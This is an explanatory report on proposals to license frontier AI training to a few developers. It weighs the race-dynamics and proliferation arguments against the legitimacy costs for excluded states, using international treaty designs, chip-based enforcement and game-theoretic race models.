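# Restricting frontier AI to a few developers: the safety gains and the legitimacy cost of excluding most states

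## What licensing a few frontier developers means and who is left out

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would require a license to train the most capable models and grant it only to a few companies in one country or a small group of countries. The licensed group consists of these companies and the states that host them. An excluded state is one where no developer may train such models, even if its citizens can buy access to them. As of December 2026, no international licensing regime of this kind exists. People who debate whether to create one weigh the safety that fewer developers might bring against the drawbacks of forbidding most of the world's governments to build the technology themselves.

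### Frontier training and compute

Frontier training means training AI models that are at least as capable as the best existing ones. The definition is relative, so the threshold for restriction rises whenever someone produces a better model.

A new model begins as a network of random numbers. Computers adjust those numbers repeatedly while processing a very large body of data, until the network can write software or solve mathematical problems. The finished numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. Developers need data, algorithms and compute, which is the computing power used to train and run models, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. More compute improves general performance fairly predictably, so the leading companies have good reason to keep buying it. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024),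 large-scale training often takes thousands of these chips in a high-performance cluster, inside a data centre that draws a great deal of power.

Chips interest regulators more than data sets, algorithms or finished models do, because anyone can copy those as files. A chip is a physical object that a supplier can refuse to sell and an inspector can count. A cluster of thousands is hard to hide, and a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips.

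Compute is a somewhat unsteady measure of capability. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $10 million in two years, and many more developers could afford a capability that only the richest can afford today.

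The way developers train models has also changed. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis on how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their combined compute. The share used for pre-training, the first long run over mostly internet text, falls from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026. Over the same period, the share used for post-training, the later rounds that improve a model at particular kinds of task, rises from about 5% to 55%. If those numbers are roughly right, a licence that covered only the big pre-training run would miss most of the training.

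### What a licence would permit, forbid and require

In this debate, a licence is a public authority's permission to do frontier training under stated conditions, and anyone without one is banned from doing it. The most concrete description, in Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), concerns American domestic law. Smith divides the work into acquiring the hardware, training the model and deploying it, and notes that a government could require a licence at any of these stages. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another before offering the model to customers.

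Smith suggests that a developer should have to control who can reach the weights, run programmes against insider threats and use protected hardware. It would also have to test the model for dangerous capabilities at intervals during training and again before release, then monitor its use after release and report trouble. Smith conceded that the science of testing was in its infancy, which matters a good deal if a permit depends on the result.

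Under the licence conditions, an unlicensed company could not start a frontier training run, and a data-centre operator could not host one for it. A strict monitoring condition would probably also end open-weight releases at the frontier, even if the rules never mentioned them. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough compute can run or alter the models, and the developers cannot monitor how others use their copies. Ending these releases would affect Chinese companies most, because they lead in open-weight models.

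Licensing does not by itself exclude any country. Smith's version would be open to any applicant who met the conditions, though he warns that badly designed rules could lock in a handful of powerful companies. The international proposals also limit developers by number, name or location, which excludes some states. The proposals differ widely in what they offer those states.

Nobody has the authority to issue such a licence internationally. Ho and colleagues list certification and licensing as functions an international body might perform, but in 2023 they found little oversight or certification under way. The United Nations said in a 2024 press release that no global framework governed AI. New institutions have been created since then. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, and in the same month 29 countries signed the founding agreement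 of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to a commentary on the Chinese news site ECNS (2026). Neither is a licensing authority. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, while the Organization has a mandate to coordinate governance and help developing countries build capacity.

The closest rule to such licensing now in force is an American one, which rations China's access to training compute without a treaty. Since 19 November 2026, Chinese companies have needed an American licence to use advanced American chips in data centres abroad above a threshold equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters coverage, also reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects the wait between its major releases to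 grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its foreign data centres.

### Developers and host states in late 2026

How many companies would "a few" be? The answer depends on where one draws the line, and the line moves.

A common measure of AI models is the Intelligence Index, in which the firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in late November 2026 with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. OpenAI, Google and Meta also ranked above the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47. The same article lists Moonshot, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi as China's frontier laboratories. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that the newest model from Europe's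 entrant, the French company Mistral, scored 38 in October, the best result from outside the United States and China.

Other tests produce different rankings. The Chinese SuperCLUE ranking for November put Google's Gemini 4 Argon first, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026). SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, appears in neither of these November accounts, but Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) recorded it among the leaders in July.

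| Developer | Host state | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | First on the index in late November (Tom's Hardware) |
| OpenAI | United States | Second on the index in mid-November (Artificial Analysis) |
| Google | United States | First on SuperCLUE in November (HK01) |
| Meta | United States | Ahead of all Chinese developers in late November (Tom's Hardware) |
| SpaceXAI | United States | 54 points in July, when the leader had 60 (Artificial Analysis) |
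| Moonshot AI | China | Best Chinese and best open-weight model in November (Tom's Hardware) |
| DeepSeek | China | Second among Chinese developers on SuperCLUE (HK01) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | Third among Chinese developers on SuperCLUE (HK01) |
| Alibaba | China | In a close group behind Z.ai on SuperCLUE (HK01) |
| Xiaomi | China | Ahead of Mistral in October (Downing) |
| Mistral | France | Best outside the United States and China in October (Downing) |

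That makes eleven developers in three host states. A stricter standard would include only the five American companies, while a looser one would add ByteDance and MiniMax, which both scored higher than Xiaomi on SuperCLUE.

The date matters as much as the cut-off. At the start of June 2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 on the index. By 17 July six developers did, two of them Chinese, and Google was not one of the six. A regime that had closed its list that week on that measure would have shut out the company whose model topped SuperCLUE four months later. (The July and November index scores are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed its method in between.)

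Estimates of how far followers trail leaders also vary. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open-weight models about four months behind closed ones. By late November, Tom's Hardware thought the Chinese lag might reach nine months, given tighter chip rules and stronger American defences against distillation (training a model on a better model's answers).

Some states just outside this group have real but smaller programmes. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, written when OpenAI's GPT-5 led the field, lists only seven countries with a model among the top 200. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) relays how far each country's best model trailed the American one: China by 5.3 months, South Korea by 5.9, France by 7.0, the United Kingdom by 7.7, Canada by 7.8 and Israel by 11.6. Hardware is even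 more concentrated. By Microsoft's count, 86% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States and China.

If only those two countries could host frontier training, 191 of the 193 UN member states would be excluded. Most of them currently lack the means to train frontier models, so the ban would forbid something they already cannot do. South Korea, France, Britain, Canada and Israel are within a year of the frontier and would have to give up that position.

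### Three kinds of exclusion

Licensing can leave a state out in different ways, which debates tend to conflate. The rules can bar the state from developing frontier models. It can lack a say in who gets a licence, on what terms, and who inspects. Or its people can lack access to the resulting systems. Ho and colleagues list the corresponding functions separately (building frontier systems, setting and monitoring standards, and distributing access) and note that institutions could divide the work in several ways. A regime could therefore forbid a state to train models but give it a vote on the conditions and guarantee it access, or it could withhold all three.

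In the United Arab Emirates, AI use is far ahead of AI development. In March 2026, 70.1% of people there used AI, compared with 48.6% in Norway, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Yet the UAE is not among the seven countries with a model in Microsoft's top 200. Microsoft sells AI services, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that a country can prosper by using AI without building at the frontier. The gap is still real, but it reflects what the UAE has achieved, since no international rule stops the country from trying to catch up. Licensing could leave AI use there unchanged and still prohibit the UAE from closing the gap.

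No ban is needed to exclude people from using AI, either. According to Microsoft, 27.5% of people in the Global North used AI in the same quarter, compared with 15.4% in the Global South.

An often-cited figure on who decides the rules comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. The advisory body counted which governments had endorsed each of seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN system. Of the 193 UN member states, 118 had taken part in none. Seven had taken part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and none of the 29 in its Western group.

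The sample consisted of:

- the OECD and G20 AI principles (both 2019)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley and Seoul declarations from the AI safety summits (2023 and 2024)

Some of these initiatives have restricted membership, and a country outside the G7 cannot join a G7 statement. The count also leaves out the UN's own instruments, including two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, and does not treat a state as a participant merely because the European Union or African Union took part. According to slides from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, nine of the top 60 AI nations are among the 118. The figure is therefore good evidence that most governments took no part in developing the early, mostly non-binding texts. It is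 weaker evidence about 2026, when every member state has a seat in the UN's new dialogue. Participation also did not correspond to having a strong AI industry, since Germany, Italy and Japan joined all seven initiatives but are not among Microsoft's seven model-building countries.

### The argument for and against

Supporters of a small licensed group worry most about race dynamics and proliferation. Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work in order to be first. In a passage Qian quotes, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, firms or groups through published weights, theft or independent development.

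Supporters of restriction argue that with fewer developers, each faces less competition and has less reason to skip a test or rush a release. There are also fewer sets of model weights to steal, and a licence can forbid publishing them. Inspectors have fewer sites to watch, and because frontier training needs conspicuous amounts of hardware, most of it in two countries, a few governments could enforce the rules. Countries that give up training could still get the medicine, software and income that the models produce, because the licensed group can share access. Supporters also argue that a capability that could cause a catastrophe anywhere should not be left to open competition, and that waiting for 193 governments to agree would take too long given the pace of the technology.

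Critics answer that the arrangement would give a few companies and their governments power over everyone else, and that no one outside could hold them to account. The UN's advisory body holds that people affected by the technology should have a meaningful part in governing it, and that as AI spreads, the idea that any group of states could or should control it will look increasingly like an illusion. In an ECNS commentary, Hao Shinan and Liu Jiaqi present the Chinese version of the complaint, which is that safety must not become a pretext for cutting countries off and that developing countries want computing power and an equal say as well as finished products. Critics also doubt that excluded states would comply. Governments that resent the rules might set up rival institutions or train models in secret, and the race and the spread of capability would then continue out of inspectors' sight.

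## Proposals to restrict frontier training and their terms for outsiders

How excluded states respond to a licensing regime would depend partly on its terms, which vary widely among the published proposals. Four designs cover most of the range. Two of them date from 2023, when GPT-4 was still the leading AI model.

### Four designs

The mildest proposal would certify governments and let them license developers. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would check whether a country's AI rules met international standards and were enforced. Developers in a certified country could train whatever its rules allowed. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian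 AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could found the organization and use their trade policies to draw others in. The plan excludes military and intelligence systems, which is a large gap if the worry is an arms race.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper he posted online in July 2025, combines certification with a joint project. He describes four institutions:

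- national regulators, who might eventually have to approve each frontier training run in advance
- an international agency that monitors those regulators
- a chip agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that bars sales of advanced chips to countries without certified regulation
- a public-private partnership, led by the United States and joined by its allies, that does the frontier training

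Under the first three, any country with approved regulation could still host frontier developers. The partnership would later absorb the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries, so by the end the allies would control most frontier development.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed giving a single laboratory a monopoly on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of the computation a run uses). Cloud companies in member countries would block such runs by anyone else, so even American companies would have to stop. Any country could join the consortium. The authors expected to lower the limit as algorithms improved. They did not discuss whether governments would accept the plan.

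The strictest design is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban all parties from training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Belfield puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twenty times that limit. The treaty would also cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP and require developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency.

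| | Certification | Four institutions | MAGIC | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may train at the frontier | Developers in certified countries | Developers under certified regulators, later the US-led partnership | One joint laboratory | Nobody, unless the agency's council approves an exception |
| Who decides | Participating states, possibly a few at first | An international agency, with the United States leading the partnership | Member states, under voting rules still to be written | A 15-member council and a conference of all parties |
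| What outsiders must give up | Freedom to regulate AI as they like | The same, and eventually a separate place at the frontier | All training above the limit | Training above the limit, unmonitored chip clusters and some research |
| What they get | Trade with certified countries | Advanced chips and a share of the benefits | Scientific and economic benefits, but little access to the research | Tracked chips, permitted uses of AI and a vote |
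| What happens if they refuse | Lost exports, and possibly no chips | No advanced chips | No AI chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment | No chips, then sanctions, and sabotage or military force as a last resort |

All four designs rely mainly on the threat of withholding chips to persuade other countries to cooperate. This threat matters even to a country with no plans to train a frontier model, because running AI services at scale also takes advanced chips. It is strongest against countries that import all their chips and weakest against China, which is trying to make its own.

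The draft treaty is the most specific about voting. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council gets a fixed seat on the agency's council, and the conference of all parties elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Every member has one vote and none has a veto, so the ten elected members could pass even a decision that requires a two-thirds majority without the five permanent members. Any party can block an amendment. On paper, these rules give excluded states more say than the other designs specify.

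MAGIC offers outsiders a weaker position. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted as many countries as possible to observe the ban, but accepted that security might require keeping most of them out of the advanced research. They would choose staff by expertise, conflicts of interest and security checks, with international representation "as possible". A country could therefore give up its own programme without having any of its scientists in the laboratory that replaced it.

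The treaty is also much harder to leave. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment within that time. It could end up with less hardware than a state that never signed, although both would face the threat of force if they pursued superintelligence. A government that doubts the treaty will last therefore has some reason not to sign.

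### Privilege for a few and prohibition for all

Belfield's partnership would let its members go on building better models while other states could not. The draft treaty would give no state that privilege, since the United States and China would have to stop as well. They would also give up the most, because most other countries have no frontier programme to close. Countries such as Kenya and Indonesia could not then complain that the United States was building what it forbade to others.

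MAGIC falls between the two. No state could keep a national frontier programme, but frontier research would continue in a facility that only a few countries' scientists could enter. Certification is formally the most open of the four, since any country can qualify, but the founders would write the standards before most countries had joined.

An equal prohibition also has a weakness, because countries start from unequal positions. The draft treaty requires each party to move chip clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, into declared sites within its own jurisdiction. The chips therefore stay in the countries that already have them, and most of the world's capacity is in the United States or China. The treaty also gives parties no right to models they did not train. OpenAI could keep GPT-6 Astra and go on adjusting it with runs of up to 10²³ FLOP, while a South Korean company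 starting from scratch would have to stay under 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that OpenAI did not face when it trained Astra.

The treaty would therefore apply the same rules to all states from now on, but it would leave them unequal in what they already have. How much that inequality matters depends on how useful today's models remain and on the terms on which their owners sell access. Excluded states would also gain something, because the leaders could no longer extend their lead through large training runs.

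Negotiators could reduce the unfairness by letting the laggards catch up before the ban took effect, but *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to think this would be riskier. Existing models help researchers build the next ones, so each advance makes the following one faster. The higher the level at which everyone stops, the less time anyone who cheated would need to reach something dangerous.

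### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published another plan for an equal prohibition, which would pause frontier training for about ten years by changing the chips. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained how it would work in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs. Governments would meanwhile register existing chips and verify that nobody was using them for training.

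Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen added in Mint that owners would phase out the old chips once enough new ones were available. The plan would then be more equal on hardware than the draft treaty, since the stock of training chips would shrink everywhere. That could take a long time. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and new AI chips take longer still to displace older ones. Until then, the countries with the most training chips would be best placed to resume training if the agreement collapsed. Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI alone.

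The inequality in models might deepen. Some inference-only chips would have the weights of one approved model built into their circuits, and those models could come only from companies that had already trained them. Buyers would have the same few frontier suppliers for a decade. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge that these developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their market power. They also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work in the open. Excluded states could benefit from these, depending on who was admitted.

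A ban that applied equally to all states would also not give them an equal part in making it. Holliday said the researchers studied only a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause, with other states joining if possible. A similar plan by the AI Futures Project, a research group, starts with the same two countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) outlines that plan: the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. After a pause, the question of who may train would return, and today's leaders would still have most of the experience.

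Neither plan has much support from the companies it would affect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

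### Whether governments could enforce the limits

In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected licensing altogether in Normal Tech's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that a malicious developer will not apply for a licence, so regulators have to find unlicensed training by watching data centres. But the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Training Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, took 384 chips and two months, and they estimated that it cost less than $1 million. Regulators would have to watch ever smaller clusters until there were too many to police, so licensing would gain them "a few years" at most.

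Opponents also argued that licensing entrenches incumbents. If only a handful of companies were allowed to build the best models, a security flaw in one model could expose thousands of products that rely on it. The licensed companies would also gain more influence over policy and could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

Falcon is a poor guide to the frontier in 2026. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, at least 260 times as many as Falcon used. A project that size would be hard to hide or pass off as something else. Supporters of restriction also point to the supply chain. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), one Dutch company makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic chips.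 Governments could track new chips from the factory or, if that failed, halt production.

*The Closing Window* (2026) rates chips that manufacturers have already sold as considerably harder to track than new production. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a low-tech answer, at least for known developers, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the laboratories and read the companies' messages, code and compute records.

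These replies are fairly convincing for a licence that applies only to the frontier, because the biggest training runs have become larger and more conspicuous. They are less convincing for a ban at a fixed level because, as algorithms improve, a run below the limit produces a better model each year, which is the problem Narayanan and Kapoor described. Developers can also get more from a model after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can show frontier-level ability when users spend more compute on each answer, for instance by having the model try a problem many times.

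The enforcement objection therefore applies more strongly to the equal prohibitions than to the unequal ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause between two rivals who both comply while their stocks of compute keep growing. This growth shortens the time a secret project would need to overtake the frozen frontier, which makes the agreement harder to sustain. Cooperation can last into the 32nd month if monitoring costs half the model's baseline, but it fails from the start if monitoring costs twice the baseline. The model is stylised and its timings are not forecasts, but 32 months is well short of the five-year pause the AI Futures Project wants.

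To stay ahead of better algorithms, the draft treaty would let the agency lower the training limit and ban some research. The agency's director-general could lower the limit at once for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. Countries would have to outlaw the banned research, which could include work on more efficient training methods, and the agency might monitor where former AI researchers live and work to check compliance. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that enforcement would require "increasingly draconian surveillance measures". The treaty's drafters seem to agree with them about how intrusive enforcement would be, if not about whether it is justified.

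Supporters have a weaker answer on entrenchment. Belfield argues that frontier runs will soon cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, so regulation would affect only companies that could afford them. He also thinks a joint allied project would be more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state. The cost argument holds only while training stays that expensive. If better algorithms let a company in Seoul or Toronto afford a frontier run, the licence rather than the cost would keep it out. Belfield accepts that significant algorithmic improvements, or advances in training across scattered sites, would make his proposals "much less motivating".

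## How the number of competing developers affects safety

Supporters of licensing only a few developers expect each one to feel less pressure to rush. Researchers can't rerun the AI race with a different number of companies, so they have examined this claim mainly through game theory, in which each competitor makes its best choice given what the others choose. Most of their models support the claim, at least in part. But in the two models below that give figures for different numbers of developers, going from two developers to one reduces the danger more than going from many to two.

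### The basic race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race to build the first very powerful AI. It has n teams and the following rules:

1. Each team draws a capability c at random, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
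4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, so μ determines how much skill matters. A careless team can beat a much more skilled one when μ is 0.5, but carelessness rarely changes the result when μ is 10.

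If two bitter rivals, with μ = 1 and e = 1, each know neither their own capability nor the other's, they face the same choice, so they pick the same s and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, which here equals s, so the higher chance of winning adds 0.01 × s to its expected payoff. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, its AI is 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. A team therefore gains by cutting safety when s is above 0.5 and by adding safety when s is below 0.5. Both teams settle at 0.5, where neither gains by changing its choice (a Nash equilibrium), and the chance of disaster is 50%.

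With five teams, the same cut in safety still raises a team's chance of winning by 0.01. The expected loss is smaller, though, because each team wins only a fifth of the time and so rarely bears the consequences of its own carelessness. Safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. In general, teams choose a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The answer changes if teams know more. A team that knows its own capability but not its rivals' chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weak teams take more risk and strong ones take more care. If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best two matters, and the leader chooses s = Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader sets its safety at 0.3. The runner-up could match that score only by dropping all its precautions, and winning that way would be worth nothing to it because disaster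 would be certain. The more teams there are, the smaller the average gap between the best two, and the less care the leader takes.

Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ | e | Two teams | Five teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Only its own | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% | 91% |
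| Only its own | 5 | 0.5 | 3% | 1.3% | 17% |
| Only its own | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

More teams can therefore make the race safer, but only when capability matters a lot and each team knows nothing about the others. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, a race between two teams goes wrong only if both have a capability below 1.5, since any team above that takes full precautions. With five teams the threshold rises to 3, but it is rare for all five to fall below it. With ten teams the threshold is 5.5, which no team can reach, so even the most capable team skips some precautions and the risk rises again.

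This exception is small, because at that level of enmity five teams are safer than two only once μ passes about 3.8, when the risk is already down to about 5%. Armstrong and colleagues thought that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and recommended encouraging teams to merge. Today's developers can also see each other's scores in public rankings, but not everything their competitors' unreleased models can do.

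These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, a team can achieve complete safety by going slower, which no real developer can do. The model also excludes accidents by the teams that lose.

### Laggards and uncertainty about rivals

The basic model does not track progress over time, so no team can fall behind and react. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe asked when a state will deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If two states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind (the laggard) is not very capable, the laggard holds back from unsafe deployment unless it catches up. A clear gap is then safer than a close race. If the two are highly hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it gambles for the lead by cutting corners on safety, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

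People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competing with an opponent chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to the opponent's last move and to their own position, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. However, this was a game, and the participants had no company or country at stake.

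Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so the better performer does not always win in their model of two states. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead improves a state's odds of winning. A state that leads by 0.5 wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and over 99% of the time if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's odds.

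Luck also changes how information affects safety. Armstrong and colleagues had found total ignorance safest in every case. Emery-Xu and colleagues compared states that know only their own capability with states that also know each other's. States that learn they are far apart can compete less, while those that learn they are nearly level can cut safety sharply to win. On balance, sharing this information adds danger only when the race is highly decisive. They also found that a race is more dangerous the more the eventual loser can affect safety. It seems realistic that the loser could do so in AI, since a model in second place can still do harm.

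Given these results, which developers a licensing body chooses matters as much as how many. A list with one American and one Chinese company would pair developers from hostile states, and the Chinese one would be behind but capable, which is close to the case Stafford and colleagues worried about. A list with only Anthropic and OpenAI would presumably involve less enmity but a closer contest. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest that a laggard could agree not to pursue one kind of technology in return for the leader sharing other discoveries. When the rewards of leading are high, however, such a deal can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two.

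### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly find that more competitors mean more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In this model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts some of it from safety to speed. When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Consolidation helps in some environments but not all.

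The most detailed figures come from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models a "takeoff" from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to devote to making models more capable. Going faster improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins every lab.

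| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| One speed rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |

The differences arise because each lab requires a larger safety gain before it will accept a month's delay when it has more rivals. Gan measures danger as a running total called cumulative hazard. Under a common rule, the labs together accept the delay if it lowers that total by 0.25 percentage points. When labs race, each requires a reduction of 5 points if there are two labs, 8.3 if there are three and 10.6 if there are four. A racing lab requires more because it counts only its own share of the danger it creates and loses ground to its rivals while it waits.

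Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the competition so that three labs would use half their compute for research. The levels in the rows are therefore assumptions, and only the differences between them are results. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule still reduces it, to 3.8%, but the gain is much smaller. The model also assumes that adding a lab does not by itself add danger. If each lab brings its own hazard, labs may slow down as their number grows, because each is less likely to win, but total risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one lab to five.

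Fudenberg and Koh (2026) argue in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that rivals may hold back from racing even if no one stops them. In their model, two firms see each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and the firms pace themselves, with the leader stopping at some distance ahead of safety knowledge until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

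Profit alone can give firms a reason for restraint. Suppose that racing makes both firms' profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than pacing, or keeping level with safety research, but carries a constant disaster risk above 10% a year. Both firms are then better off pacing, because they would probably lose the business before they enjoyed the extra growth. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also finds that hiding internal progress makes pacing harder, since a firm could build a bigger lead before its rival noticed. Openness about progress therefore helps in this case, although it did harm in the basic model.

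This is an argument that competition between two firms can be safe, but it does not show that two firms are safer than ten, because the model never includes more than two. The same limit applies to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which assumes two evenly matched players and acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller states. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can delay deployment as well as hasten it. Some firms deploy too early to get a first-mover advantage, while others wait so that a rival makes the mistakes first. Deploying too early is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

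Gan also has a result that complicates the case for licensing. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. A licence that keeps research secret would preserve the competition that drives them. This is an ideal case, because real publication is late and incomplete, and it would also help foreign rivals. The result also doesn't account for what others might do with the findings.

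### Two licensed rivals or one joint project

Cutting the number of developers to two greatly reduces the risk but does not end the race in either of the models that allow the comparison. In the basic model with μ = 1 and e = 1, going from ten developers to two lowers the risk from 90% to 50% when nobody knows anyone's capability. In Gan's model, going from five labs to two lowers it from 81% to 53%. More than half of the original risk remains in both cases.

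The improvement could also disappear if the remaining rivals compete harder. When teams in the basic model know nothing about capabilities, the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e) affect the risk only through their product, so ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. Similarly, if the contest in Gan's model becomes twice as decisive, each of two labs would demand a 9.5-point reduction in hazard before accepting a month's delay, more than each of three labs demanded before. A licence could intensify competition in this way if it made first place more valuable by protecting the winner from newcomers.

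A single joint project has no rivals, so in the basic model it would choose complete safety. In Gan's formula, a single lab moves at the same pace as labs under the common rule, which gives a 6% risk. On these figures, the last merger reduces risk more than all the earlier ones.

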